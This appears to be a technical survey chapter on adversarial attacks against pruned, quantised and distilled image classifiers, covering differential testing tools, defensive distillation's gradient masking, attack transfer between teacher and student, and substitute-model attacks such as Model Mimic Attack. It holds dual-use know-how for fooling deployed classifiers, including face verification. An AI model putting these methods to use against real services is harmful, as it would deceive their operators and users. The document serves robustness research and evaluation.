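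DFLARE was tested on 21 pairs of models, with students made by pruning, quantisation or distillation. Each test used 500 images per pair, allowed 180 seconds per image and was repeated five times. DFLARE found a disagreement every time, after an average of 25 queries, where one query means running both models on one image. DiffChaser needed an average of 3,643. The table shows selected results.

| Dataset | Student | DFLARE queries | DiffChaser queries | DiffChaser success |
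|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16, pruned | 5.8 | 2,453 | 99.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16, distilled | 5.8 | 2,761 | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16, quantised | 26.2 | 2,129 | 80.1% |
| MNIST | LeNet-5, 8-bit | 117.0 | 6,041 | 99.7% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50, quantised | 19.2 | 1,702 | 21.1% |
| ImageNet | ResNeXt-101, quantised | 34.5 | 2,030 | 12.0% |

All three VGG-16 students were within one percentage point of their teacher's accuracy, but finding inputs on which the quantised one disagreed with the teacher took more than four times as many queries. In the DIVA experiments, too, quantised students stayed closer to their teachers than pruned ones did.

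The number of queries needed to find a disagreement can therefore help an engineer choose between students that look equally good. In another test, DFLARE's designers made 13 copies of a VGG-16 and pruned a different layer in each. Every copy's accuracy was within 0.1 points of the original's, but finding an input on which the copy and the original disagreed took many more queries when the pruned layer was late in the network than when it was early.

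The running times are less reliable than the query counts. For a quantised PlainNet-20, the average in the main test was 0.47 seconds per image, so at least about 91% of images must have taken five seconds or less. Yet in a separate test with a five-second limit, DFLARE succeeded on only 10.9% of images.

### How much the probabilities help

DFLARE's lead over DiffChaser does not show how much comparing the two models' probabilities helps. DiffChaser works on a whole population of images, 1,000 in its published tests, so at that size its first round alone uses far more queries than DFLARE usually needs in total. And when DFLARE finishes after four or five queries, as it did with several students, its score has had little chance to guide the search.

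In an ablation, removing the reward for new outputs lowered DFLARE's average success rate to 83.1%. On an 8-bit LeNet-1, the rate fell to 41.4% and the average number of queries rose from 84 to 8,141. When two models nearly agree, the gap between their top probabilities probably does little to guide a search, much as the KL gradient fades. Choosing operations at random increased queries by only about 5%. No version of DFLARE left out the probability gap, so the ablation does not measure how much the gap contributes.

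Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024), in *DiffGAN*, ran a comparison that comes closer. Their tool uses a genetic algorithm to vary the inputs of an image generator, rewarding images that make two models' soft predictions differ and images unlike those already found. They also tried each reward separately, on two pairs of CIFAR-10 classifiers:

| Reward | Disagreements, first pair | Disagreements, second pair |
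|---|---|---|
| Different predictions only | 109,146 | 90,811 |
| Varied images only | 14,538 | 11,746 |
| Both | 80,700 | 62,596 |

Rewarding differences between the paired classifiers' predictions produced more than seven times as many disagreements as rewarding variety, although the images were more alike. This is good evidence that soft predictions can guide a search without gradients. It doesn't establish how large the benefit is for compressed models, because the classifiers were trained separately and the comparison search was guided by variety rather than unguided.

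### Repairing the student's answers

The student's probabilities can also help recover the teacher's label, which DREPAIR, a small network introduced with DFLARE, predicts from them. Its training set had equal numbers of ordinary images and images that DFLARE had altered. On new images of both kinds, DREPAIR corrected an average of 32.7% of the disagreements but created new ones on 4.2% of the ordinary images.

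DREPAIR could create more disagreements than it fixes in normal use, where disagreements are rare. An 8-bit ResNet-20 disagreed with its teacher on 62 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. DREPAIR corrected 15% of the disagreements that DFLARE found for this pair, but created new ones on 0.52% of ordinary images. At those rates, it would fix about 9 of the 62 and add about 52. When DFLARE's designers retested it on six repaired students, it still succeeded on every image, although it needed 1.5 to 4.5 times as many queries.

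### How large the changes are, and which model is right

DFLARE's 100% success rate is not comparable with DIVA's joint success rate. DFLARE has no perturbation budget, so it can keep adding noise and blur until the labels differ. It also counts any difference in labels as a success, even if the teacher or both models are wrong. DiffChaser is stricter because it limits the change to each pixel and requires one model to keep the original label, but that model can be the student.

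*Generating Adversarial Inputs Using A Black-box Differential Technique* (Matos Júnior, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2020) describes DAEGEN, a gradient-free search that changes one random pixel at a time. Its score is the difference between two models' outputs minus a multiple of the Euclidean distance from the original image, which penalises large changes. On pairs of separately trained ImageNet classifiers, DAEGEN succeeded on 99.2% of images with an average of 950 queries.

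DAEGEN's changes were sometimes larger and sometimes smaller than those of tools with access to the models' weights. On MNIST, their average Euclidean distance was 6.7, compared with 2.6 for DLFuzz, which succeeded on 91.8% of images. On photographs from a self-driving car, it was 7.1, compared with at least 25.8 for DeepXplore. A small Euclidean distance can still include large changes to a few pixels. DAEGEN may change a pixel from 0 to 255, while DIVA limits each pixel's change to 8.

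Repeated changes can also make an image unrecognisable. Aghababaeyan and colleagues asked three people to judge digits produced by DRfuzz, another tool that repeatedly alters existing images. The judges rejected between 18% and 25% of the digits, although DRfuzz filters out unrealistic images. DFLARE has no such filter, but it usually stops after fewer than 30 changes, so its images may be less distorted.

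The same researchers checked which model was right when two MNIST classifiers disagreed. Across 4,000 recognisable images from DiffGAN, only the more accurate model was right on 66%, only the less accurate one on 23%, and neither on 11%. If the more accurate model were the teacher, about a third of the disagreements would not count as joint successes. That share could be quite different for a model and its compressed copy. A fair comparison with DIVA would give DFLARE the same perturbation budget of 8/255 and count only the images that the teacher still classifies correctly.

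No search of this kind can show that a student has no remaining disagreements with its teacher. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) instead bounds how far a pruned or quantised network's behaviour can depart from the original's. These guarantees are probabilistic and hold at a confidence level the engineer chooses, so an attacker may still find rare disagreements.

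## Ordinary attacks and transfer between teacher and student

Ordinary attacks, which follow the student's own gradients and ignore the teacher, work very well on most students. PGD fooled the quantised networks in the DIVA experiments on more than 98% of images. Vemparala and colleagues pruned two CIFAR-10 classifiers, ResNet20 and the deeper ResNet56, by 50%, then ran PGD on the pruned and unpruned versions with a budget of 2, apparently on the 0–255 scale. Accuracy fell to chance within five steps for the ResNet20s and ten for the ResNet56s.

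Some students appear to resist such attacks, but a failed attack does not prove that a model has no adversarial examples close to its inputs. The best-known case of such apparent resistance is a defence that used distillation.

### Defensive distillation

*Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, by Nicolas Papernot and colleagues, sets out the procedure in four steps:

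1. Train a network with its softmax at a high temperature $T$, such as 100.
2. Record its soft predictions for the training images at the same temperature.
3. Train a second network of the same size on those predictions, again at temperature $T$.
4. Use the second network at temperature 1.

Defensive distillation trains a second network on the soft labels of a first network of the same size, so it does not compress the model. Papernot and colleagues expected the soft labels to produce a smoother model, whose output would change less when someone altered the input.

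Defensive distillation was tested against an attack that sets a few pixels at a time to fully on or fully off until the network gives a wrong answer chosen by the attacker. The attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. In *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (July 2016), Papernot and McDaniel reported that the defence also stopped FGSM.

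The same month, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) defeated defensive distillation with small changes to the original pixel attack. At temperature 100, the modified attack produced the attacker's chosen label on 96.4% of MNIST images and changed fewer than 5% of the pixels on average. On a network without the defence, it succeeded 86% of the time and needed to change more pixels. Carlini and Wagner had tuned the attack for distilled networks, so the higher success rate doesn't show that the defence made networks more vulnerable, but the defence clearly gave no protection.

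*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) introduced three stronger attacks, one for each common way of measuring the size of a change to an image. All three succeeded against distilled networks on every image tested. Distillation did force the attacks to make somewhat larger changes. When the target was a randomly chosen wrong answer, the average Euclidean distance between the original and altered images rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, a distance of 0.60 is only about 3 brightness levels out of 255.

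Raising the distillation temperature had seemed to improve security. On MNIST, the original pixel attack succeeded 91% of the time at temperature 1, 24% at temperature 5 and 0.5% at temperature 100. But with one of the new attacks, the correlation between temperature and the size of the change needed to fool the model was −0.05, or practically zero.

### How large logits hide the gradient

During training, the softmax divides the logits by $T$. The probabilities still have to match the labels, so the network learns to produce logits about $T$ times larger. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the ten logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at temperature 100. After training, the network runs at temperature 1, so the softmax no longer divides them by $T$.

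The earlier example had logits of 6, 2 and 0 for a BMW, a garbage truck and a carrot. Defensive distillation at temperature 100 would turn them into roughly 600, 200 and 0. The last two columns of the table give the factor that multiplies each logit's gradient in the cross-entropy gradient.

| Class | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Factor at T = 1 | Factor after dividing by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
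| BMW (correct) | 600 | 1 | 0 | −0.020 |
| Garbage truck | 200 | about 10⁻¹⁷⁴ | 0 | +0.018 |
| Carrot | 0 | about 10⁻²⁶¹ | 0 | +0.002 |

The smallest positive number in 32-bit floating point is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds both small probabilities to zero, and the softmax is then *saturated*. Each factor is the probability minus 1 for the correct class and the probability itself for the other two, so all three factors are exactly zero and PGD stops.

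Dividing the logits by 100 before the softmax restores the original factors. The division doesn't change the order of the classes or the decision boundary, so the adversarial examples already existed before it. Without the division, the model shows *gradient masking*, meaning that its gradients are useless to an attacker even though small changes to the input can still fool it.

The pixel attack can also use the logits directly. This avoids saturation, but the attack still fails because it gives all changes in the logits equal weight. Raising one class's logit from −100 to −90 has almost no effect on the probabilities, while lowering the top class's logit from 10 to 0 can change the predicted class. Larger logits make this problem worse, and the attack excludes pixels that would have helped. Carlini and Wagner therefore divided the logits by $T$ and took gradients of the resulting probabilities.

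The same division did not make FGSM work, and they could not explain why. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) later reported that TGSM, a targeted relative of FGSM, gets past the defence.

A defender can test for gradient masking by computing the attack on a different model and trying it on the defended one. Carlini and Wagner generated adversarial images that an undefended network misclassified with high confidence, requiring the wrong class's logit to exceed all the others by a margin κ. With κ = 20, nearly all of these images also fooled a second undefended network. They needed κ = 40 for all of the images to fool a distilled network. Distillation made transfer harder, but an attacker could still succeed without using the distilled network's gradients.

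Researchers now mostly attribute robustness to adversarial training and use distillation to transfer that robustness to a smaller model, according to *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026).

### Masked gradients in distilled and quantised students

Ordinary distillation also uses high temperatures, so a student may mask its gradients even when distillation isn't intended as a defence. Vemparala and colleagues distilled networks at temperature 30 and attacked them at temperature 1. The distilled ResNet20 withstood 15 steps of PGD and the distilled ResNet56 withstood 40, several times as many as the undistilled networks. The Carlini–Wagner attack, whose objective uses logits rather than cross-entropy, broke them easily. Vemparala and colleagues attribute part of the apparent resistance to saturated gradients.

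A similar doubt applies to Baishya and Manoj's *Adversarial Robustness of Distilled and Pruned Deep Learning-based Wireless Classifiers* (2024). Their networks identify which of 11 modulation schemes a radio signal uses. They distilled a teacher with 10.07 million parameters into a student with 2.83 million, then made a second student by pruning 96.5% of the weights in the first student's largest layer. After adversarially training all three, they compared both students with a network that had the first student's architecture but had learned without a teacher.

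When the perturbation was as strong as the background noise, both students were about 20 percentage points more accurate under PGD than the network without a teacher. Part of this lead comes from better accuracy in general, since the distilled student was already 8.6 points ahead on unaltered signals. Saturation may account for some of the rest. In the published algorithm, both parts of the distillation loss use temperature 10, while the finished model runs at temperature 1. The same change in temperature enlarged the logits in defensive distillation, although the later adversarial training may have reduced them again here. An attack with rescaled logits would show whether saturation contributed.

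Quantisation masks gradients differently, because rounding has zero slope. Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019), in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, attacked quantised networks with three gradient-based methods and two that estimate gradients from the outputs. They found severe masking, caused mainly by rounding the activations, and concluded that quantisation offers no robust protection.

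The evidence on binary networks is less clear. The accuracy of one binary ResNet56 never fell to the level of random guessing when Vemparala and colleagues attacked it with PGD. Binary networks also resisted a genetic algorithm that uses no gradients, so gradient masking may not be the whole explanation. But a genetic search can also fail because it is too short. The binary ResNet56 was also less accurate to begin with, classifying only 83.2% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 93.9% for the original network.

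### From the original model to the compressed one, and back

The most systematic early study of transfer is by Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2018), in *To Compress or Not to Compress*. They took a digit classifier with 99.36% accuracy on MNIST and a CIFAR-10 classifier with 85.93%, then pruned or quantised each to many different levels and retrained it for at least 300 epochs. They computed three iterative attacks in three settings:

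- on a compressed model, to fool that same model
- on the original, to fool a compressed model
- on a compressed model, to fool the original

The last setting describes someone who buys a cheap security camera and uses its model to defeat other products built from the same original.

Adversarial examples transferred in both directions between the original and compressed models when compression was moderate. Quantisation to 8 bits or more hardly changed the attacks' effect. At 4 bits, most attacks transferred slightly worse. Zhao and colleagues attributed this mainly to the loss of integer bits, which caps large weights and activations, and less to coarser rounding. If several weights hit the same cap, an attacker cannot tell from the compressed model which of them matters most in the original.

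After very heavy pruning, attacks computed on the pruned model no longer worked on the original. Zhao and colleagues report this in both their results section and their list of findings, but write the opposite in their conclusion. The pruned model had also lost much of its accuracy, so few companies would ship it.

A shared origin probably explains much of this transfer. When Zhao and colleagues trained pairs of networks separately from different random starts, only 7% of examples from the DeepFool attack transferred between the digit classifiers, and 60% between the CIFAR-10 classifiers.

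Vora, Patwari and colleagues (2023) published more detailed results for pruning in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Compressed Deep Learning Models*. They trained four networks on CIFAR-10, removed 10% to 50% of the filters and fine-tuned each pruned copy. They then generated adversarial images using each original network and tested its pruned copies on the same images. The table gives accuracy on these images, with the range across the five pruning levels.

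| Network | Original, PGD | Pruned copies, PGD | Original, DeepFool | Pruned copies, DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 7.4% | 4.1–6.7% | 40.7% | 41.8–43.0% |
| DenseNet121 | 7.1% | 6.7–7.1% | 38.7% | 35.6–38.8% |
| ResNet50 | 7.8% | 7.1–8.3% | 37.1% | 33.8–40.4% |
| VGG19 | 7.7% | 7.3–8.3% | 38.9% | 37.1–39.0% |

Vora and colleagues computed a PGD attack on the original model, and it did as much damage to the copies as to the original, and slightly more to the pruned MobileNets. Oddly, two networks pruned by another criterion kept about 18% accuracy under PGD with 10% of their filters removed, but not when pruned more heavily.

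These figures also limit the joint success rate. An image that fools only the pruned copy must be one that the original model still classifies correctly, and under PGD that was at most 7.8% of the test images. Even if we count only images that both models classified correctly before the attack, the joint success rate can't be much more than 10%. It could be higher for DeepFool, but we can't tell from equal averages whether the two models failed on the same images.

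The timing of pruning also matters. *Robustness and Transferability of Universal Attacks on Compressed Models* (2020) tested single perturbations that each work on many images. Pruning a network after training hardly affected their transfer, but perturbations computed on a network pruned during training did only about half as much harm to the full network.

### Conflicting results on quantisation

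Bernhard and colleagues found that attacks transfer very poorly between full-precision and quantised networks, and between networks with different numbers of bits. They offer two explanations. One is that the gradients of the two models point in different directions. The other is *quantisation shift*, in which rounding erases some changes to the activations and enlarges others.

With 2 bits, for example, an activation between 0 and 1 can take only the values 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. If an attack raises it from 0.40 to 0.48, both numbers round to 1/3 and the change disappears. If the attack raises it from 0.48 to 0.52, the rounded value jumps from 1/3 to 2/3, more than eight times the intended change. *David and Goliath* (2024) reports results consistent with this. As the perturbation grew, the accuracy of a 16-bit integer model fell smoothly, while that of an 8-bit model stayed level and then dropped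 in steps. How well attacks transferred from the full-precision model depended heavily on the attack and the network.

Transfer can also be much easier in one direction than in the other. *TREND* (2020) found that, among networks that rounded their input pixels to different precisions, attacks transferred far more easily from a 2-bit model than to one. *Quantization Aware Attack* (2023) likewise reports that networks with very few bits make good substitutes for attacking models with other architectures and precisions, contrary to the earlier view that attacks transfer poorly across precisions.

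Attacks that make larger changes to an image are less affected by quantization. *Exploring the Robustness and Transferability of Patch-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2024) used adversarial patches, which replace a small region of the image with no limit on how much each pixel changes. A patch computed on a full-precision ResNet-20 fooled a full-precision ResNet-56 on 84.2% of images and a 2-bit one on 75.2%.

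Newer measurements are scarce. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Securing LLMs in the Wild* that transfer attacks are often more successful against quantised models than against dense ones, but they rely on earlier work and did not measure this themselves. In the microcontroller test by Huckelberry and colleagues, an attack computed on a separate substitute model lowered the accuracy of the 8-bit and full-precision models by almost the same amount. This agrees better with Zhao and colleagues' 8-bit results than with the poor transfer that Bernhard and colleagues found.

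### Why studies disagree about robustness

The 2023 review *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* notes that experiments disagree on whether compression helps or harms robustness. Much of the disagreement comes from comparing different things.

| Study | Model used to compute the attack | Compared with | Result for the compressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vemparala and colleagues, pruning | The model under attack | Unpruned network | Less robust to PGD |
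| Vemparala and colleagues, distillation | The model under attack | Network without distillation | More robust to PGD, not to Carlini–Wagner |
| Baishya and Manoj | The model under attack | Small network without a teacher | More robust |
| Vora and colleagues | Original | Original | About equal |
| Zhao and colleagues | Original, compressed or both | Original | Little protection, except at extremes |
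| Bernhard and colleagues | Several | Full-precision network | No robust protection, but poor transfer |

Vora and colleagues conclude that pruning does not undermine robustness, while Vemparala and colleagues conclude that it does. Both can be right, because Vora and colleagues never attacked the pruned networks directly. They measured how well the original network's weaknesses persist after pruning, but a pruned network could also have new weaknesses that only an attack using its own gradients would find.

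Both distillation studies show that a small network can gain from having a teacher, but neither compares the student with its teacher. They therefore leave open whether the student is more or less robust than the teacher.

Retraining after compression can also change a network's robustness. In *An Empirical Study of the Influence of Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, Thorsteinsson, Henriksen and colleagues (2024) compressed networks by removing 80% of their structure or by rounding their values to 8 bits. Without fine-tuning, accuracy fell sharply on both ordinary and attacked images. When they compressed an adversarially trained network, ordinary fine-tuning restored its accuracy but removed much of its robustness. Fine-tuning on attacked images improved robustness in every case they report. A few epochs of training can therefore make two students of the same size differ greatly in robustness.

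Older claims that compression protects a model deserve particular caution. *Security Analysis and Enhancement of Model Compressed Deep Learning Systems* (2018) found that attacks succeeded less often as compression increased. It used FGSM and a pixel attack. Defensive distillation had stopped the same kinds of attack, but the models remained vulnerable.

### Three attacks on the same student

The next table compares a direct attack on the student, a transfer attack from the teacher and a differential attack.

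| | White-box attack on the student | Transfer attack from the teacher | Differential attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | The student's weights | The teacher's weights | Both models' weights, or a good substitute for the missing ones |
| What the search maximises | The student's loss on the correct label | The teacher's loss on the correct label | A difference between the models' outputs |
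| What happens to the teacher | It often fails too, especially if the student is a close copy | It almost always fails if the attack is strong | It usually stays right if the objective protects the correct label |
| Fair measure of success | Share of images on which the student fails | Share of images on which the student fails, with the teacher's failure rate alongside | Joint success rate |

A gradient-free differential search needs only the outputs of both models. A fair comparison of all three attacks requires the same test images and perturbation budget.

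No single measure is fair to all three attacks. If an experiment reports both the student's failures and the joint success rate, readers can judge each attack against its own goal.

### Why transfer and joint success pull in opposite directions

On images that both models classified correctly before the attack, the joint success rate is

$$P(\text{student wrong}) - P(\text{both wrong})$$

An attack that transfers better raises the second term, which lowers its joint success rate by the same amount unless it also fools the student more often. A large confidence margin κ, for example, pushes an image far past one model's decision boundary, so the image is likely to cross the other model's boundary too. An attacker who wants to fool only the student would rather move the image just past the student's boundary, without crossing the teacher's.

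The linear example shows how narrow that gap can be. The teacher's margin is $3a + b$, the student's is $3a + 4b$, and the input is $a = 1/3$, $b = 0$. All the weights are positive, so a sign-gradient attack lowers both features by the full budget whichever model the attacker computes it on, and it transfers perfectly. The table gives the budget above which each model fails, and adds a second student that copies the teacher more closely.

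| Student's margin | Attack | Student fails above | Teacher fails above |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3a + 4b$ | Ordinary | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| $3a + 4b$ | Teacher minus student | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| $3a + 1.2b$ | Ordinary | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| $3a + 1.2b$ | Teacher minus student | 0.83 | 1.00 |

Against the close copy, the ordinary attack fools the student but not the teacher at budgets between 0.24 and 0.25. The differential attack does so over a range about fourteen times as wide, but it needs more than three times the budget to fool the student. Real networks have thousands of input dimensions, and the differences between two models can add up across them, which may be why DIVA succeeded against close copies with a budget of only 8/255.

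## Attacks that distil a substitute model

An attacker can also distil a substitute from an online service's answers and use it to attack the service, or a third model that the attacker has never queried. When the target is the service, the victim is the teacher, which DIVA and Spear are designed not to fool. Experiments with substitutes still help to show what soft predictions reveal, because researchers can train the same substitute on soft predictions or on hard labels and compare the results.

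Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, describe a version in which the attacker needs no training set. The attacker makes up inputs and labels them with the victim model's outputs. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) points out that these inputs need not look like real examples, so the attacker can choose inputs that reveal the most about the victim's decision boundary.

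### How Model Mimic Attack works

Lukyanov, Perminov and colleagues (2024), in *Model Mimic Attack*, choose those inputs by attacking the substitute itself. Their attacker sees the teacher's soft predictions but not its weights, and builds new students for each image. The main teacher was a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10 or on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. With the most successful student, a small convolutional network, the attack runs as follows:

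1. **Query.** The attacker sends the teacher the target image and ten other images, and records the soft predictions.
2. **Distil.** The attacker trains a student until it closely reproduces those predictions.
3. **Attack the student.** Ten steps of PGD, with a budget of 0.05, produce each of ten adversarial examples. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that budget is about 13 brightness levels out of 255.
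4. **Check.** The attacker sends the examples to the teacher. An example succeeds if the teacher gives the same wrong answer as the student.
5. **Repeat.** The attacker adds the failed examples to the training set, with the teacher's soft predictions for them, and returns to step 2.

Each failed example is a point near the target image where the student predicted the teacher's output incorrectly. Retraining corrects the student there, so the next attack has to exploit a different weakness.

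### What the guarantee requires

Lukyanov and colleagues prove that this loop eventually finds an adversarial example for the teacher. Their Theorem 4.1 makes three assumptions:

- On every training point, the student and teacher choose the same class, and no class probability differs by as much as $\tau/4$, where $\tau$ is a tolerance fixed in advance.
- Within the perturbation budget, the gradient of the difference between the two soft predictions never exceeds some number $\beta$, which is the same in every round.
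- PGD finds an adversarial example for the student in every round.

The proof relies on the fact that an endless sequence of points within the budget cannot keep all its members far apart. Some new example must therefore fall within $\tau/(4\beta)$ of an earlier one. The student matches the teacher to within $\tau/4$ at the earlier point, and the short move to the new one can change the difference by at most another $\tau/4$. The two soft predictions then differ by less than $\tau/2$ in any class. If the student's wrong class leads the next by more than $\tau$, the teacher must choose the same wrong class. (The published proof uses a looser bound and asks for a lead of $2\tau$.)

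This last step has a gap, because the attacker fixes $\tau$ before training but learns the size of the lead only after running PGD. An example that barely crosses the student's decision boundary may have a lead smaller than any tolerance the attacker chose.

The theorem also gives no limit on the number of rounds. A CIFAR image has 3,072 values, and in that many dimensions at least $2^{3072}$ points can lie within the budget while staying half the budget apart. The theorem does not imply that every image has an adversarial example, either. If the teacher is right everywhere within the budget, a student that copies it closely enough will be right too, so PGD will fail and the third assumption will not hold.

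### How many queries the attack needs

The table gives the average number of queries each attack makes before finding its first adversarial example for the teacher. Square is a random search, NES estimates the teacher's gradient from its outputs, and MCG first trains on data similar to the teacher's.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Model Mimic Attack, small student | 32.8 | 24 |
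| Model Mimic Attack, ResNet18 student | 530 | 407 |
| MCG | 130 | 48 |
| Square | 368 | 193 |
| NES | 3,578 | 4,884 |

The attack with the small student needed far fewer queries than any of the other attacks, even though its budget on CIFAR-100 was half that of Square, NES and MCG. Larger students did worse because they needed more data. With a ResNet34 student, the average rose to 4,160 queries.

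These averages seem to leave out some queries. The ResNet18 student started from 600 labelled images, but the reported average for CIFAR-10 is only 530. If the count also omits the small student's starting images, that student's true average is about 43, still well below Square's.

The teachers were also weak, classifying only 82% of CIFAR-10 images and 47% of CIFAR-100 images correctly, and such models are probably easier to fool. On CIFAR-10, repeating the loop raised the share of examples that transferred only slightly, from 66% after the first round to 72% after the nineteenth. A student trained on about ten images was thus nearly as useful as one trained on 190, which suggests that the attack relied more on weaknesses common to many networks than on a detailed copy of this teacher.

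### A version with a limit on the number of rounds

*Contract And Conquer* (Chistyakova and Pautov, 2026), a follow-up that shares an author with Model Mimic Attack, does give a limit. It shrinks the search region after each failure, so that the distance between consecutive examples is at most $t$ times the previous distance, where $t$ is slightly below 1. After $n$ rounds, consecutive examples are at most $t^{\,n-1}\varepsilon$ apart, where $\varepsilon$ is the original budget.

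Suppose the teacher classified the latest example correctly. The retrained student must now give the correct class there too, with a probability at least $2m$ above that of any other class. If the student's gradient never exceeds $\gamma$, its answer cannot change anywhere within a distance of $m/\gamma$. Once the region is that small, the student has no adversarial example left in it. So if attacks on the student always succeed, as the proof assumes, the teacher must fail within about

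$$\frac{\ln(\varepsilon\gamma/m)}{\ln(1/t)}$$

rounds. With the published settings of $t = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.125$, and invented values of $\gamma = 8$ and $m = 0.1$, the limit is about 230 rounds. The ImageNet attacks used about 490 queries, of which 300 went on the starting images, and made ten examples per round. That left time for only about 19 rounds, probably too few for the guarantee to explain their success.

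This argument requires only the teacher's labels, but the theorem for Model Mimic Attack covers only soft predictions. Chistyakova and Pautov ran their attack once with labels and once with soft predictions, on 100 images per model. It succeeded on every image with either, using nearly the same number of queries. The table shows the average size of the largest pixel change, on a scale from 0 to 1.

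| Teacher | Hard labels | Soft predictions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.153 | 0.122 |
| ViT-B, ImageNet | 0.165 | 0.144 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 0.061 | 0.056 |
| ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | 0.070 | 0.050 |

Soft predictions reduced the change by 8% to 29%. Part of this difference may come from the loss used to attack the student, which was cross-entropy with hard labels and squared error with soft predictions. Even the smaller ImageNet changes, of 31 to 37 brightness levels, are several times the usual limit of 8.

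### Training on soft labels to attack a third model

Soft labels can also help an attacker who never queries the victim. In *Boosting the Adversarial Transferability of Surrogate Models with Dark Knowledge*, Yang, Xiao and Yu (2022) trained what they call a *dark surrogate model*. "Dark knowledge" is Hinton's term for the information in the probabilities of the wrong classes. The attacker first trains an ordinary network on one-hot labels, which give the correct class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. The attacker then trains a second network only on the first one's soft predictions and uses this second network to compute adversarial examples.

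The attacker alters the training images with CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one image into another, before querying the teacher for soft predictions. An image that is part cat and part car tends to make the teacher spread its probability over several classes. Standard CutMix would instead set the label by area, such as 70% cat and 30% car.

Comparing the two kinds of label on the same type of image gives the clearest evidence that the teacher's predictions help. The table shows how often attacks computed on a ResNet18 with a perturbation budget of 16/255 fooled three other ImageNet networks.

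| Training of the substitute | Inception-v3 | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, one-hot labels | 81.7% | 75.3% | 66.4% |
| CutMix images, labels set by area | 74.0% | 67.0% | 57.4% |
| CutMix images, teacher's soft predictions | 92.4% | 89.9% | 84.0% |

CutMix alone reduced transfer, but combining it with the teacher's soft predictions increased transfer. Across nine victims and three substitute architectures, the combination beat ordinary training by 8.5 to 23.6 percentage points when teacher and substitute had the same architecture, and by up to 36.8 points with other teachers. When Yang and colleagues mixed one-hot labels back into the training, attack success fell as the weight on those labels increased.

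On CIFAR-10, soft predictions for ordinary images changed attack success against other networks by only −1.8 to +3.1 points, because the teacher was so confident that its predictions were nearly one-hot. With CutMix, the gain was 17.7 to 27.0 points. In face verification, soft predictions helped even without CutMix. They raised the success rate for making ArcFace, a widely used model, reject a genuine match from 77.4% to 84.2%, and CutMix raised it further to 90.3%.

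The teacher in these tests had only the task and similar training data in common with the victims, so its soft predictions could not reveal weaknesses specific to any one victim. The substitute probably learned from the predictions which features different classes share, and attacks on such features fool many networks at once.

### One student in place of two teachers

An attack computed on several models together usually transfers better than an attack on one, but it takes longer because every step needs gradients from all of them. Pradhan, Shiwakoti and Bathuri (2025), in *Teach Me to Trick*, tried to get the same benefit from a single student. They distilled a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-161, both CIFAR-10 classifiers, into two versions of a ResNet-18 student. One version switched teachers every four epochs, and the other learned from both at once. They then used each version separately to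 attack a CIFAR-10 GoogLeNet that was not used in the training.

| Model used to compute the attack | PGD success on GoogLeNet | FGSM success on GoogLeNet | PGD time, 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 alone | 93% | 78% | 70 s |
| DenseNet-161 alone | 91% | 76% | 140 s |
| Both teachers together | 96% | 77% | 201 s |
| Student, switching teachers | 95% | 86% | 33 s |
| Student, both teachers at once | 93% | 83% | 32 s |

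Under PGD, the switching student came within a percentage point of the two teachers used together and was six times as fast. The times exclude training the student, which happens once and saves time overall only if the attacker has many images to alter. The perturbation budget was also very large. The root-mean-square change was about 25 brightness levels, and at that size even images made using a single teacher fooled GoogLeNet more than 90% of the time. A smaller budget would better test the differences between the methods.

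Raising the distillation temperature from 1 to 5 lowered PGD success with the switching student from 95% to 85%, even though the student's accuracy on ordinary images rose from 87% to 88%. So a more accurate copy is not always a better substitute model for an attack.

Pradhan and colleagues also conclude, contrary to Yang and colleagues' result, that including hard labels improves transfer, but their own figures are inconclusive. At temperature 1, adding hard labels raised PGD success by one point in one of four comparisons, left it unchanged in another and lowered it by two points in the remaining two.

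### What the other classes reveal

Ullah and Khojasteh (2026), in *ADS-C*, measured how a copied student's accuracy changes when the service softens the teacher's output probabilities. Their attacker queries the teacher, a classifier, once for each training image and trains a smaller network on the probabilities exactly as received. Raising the teacher's temperature from 1 to 4 increased the student's accuracy on two datasets and reduced it on the third.

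| Dataset | Median probability outside the top class, at temperature 1 | Change in the student's accuracy at temperature 4 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.6% | +4.7 points |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.04% | +1.6 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.00008% | −1.0 point |

Softening makes the small probabilities large enough to affect the student's training. That helps if they contain useful information about which classes resemble each other, as they seem to on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 teacher's small probabilities contained almost no such information, so softening mostly weakened the signal for the correct class.

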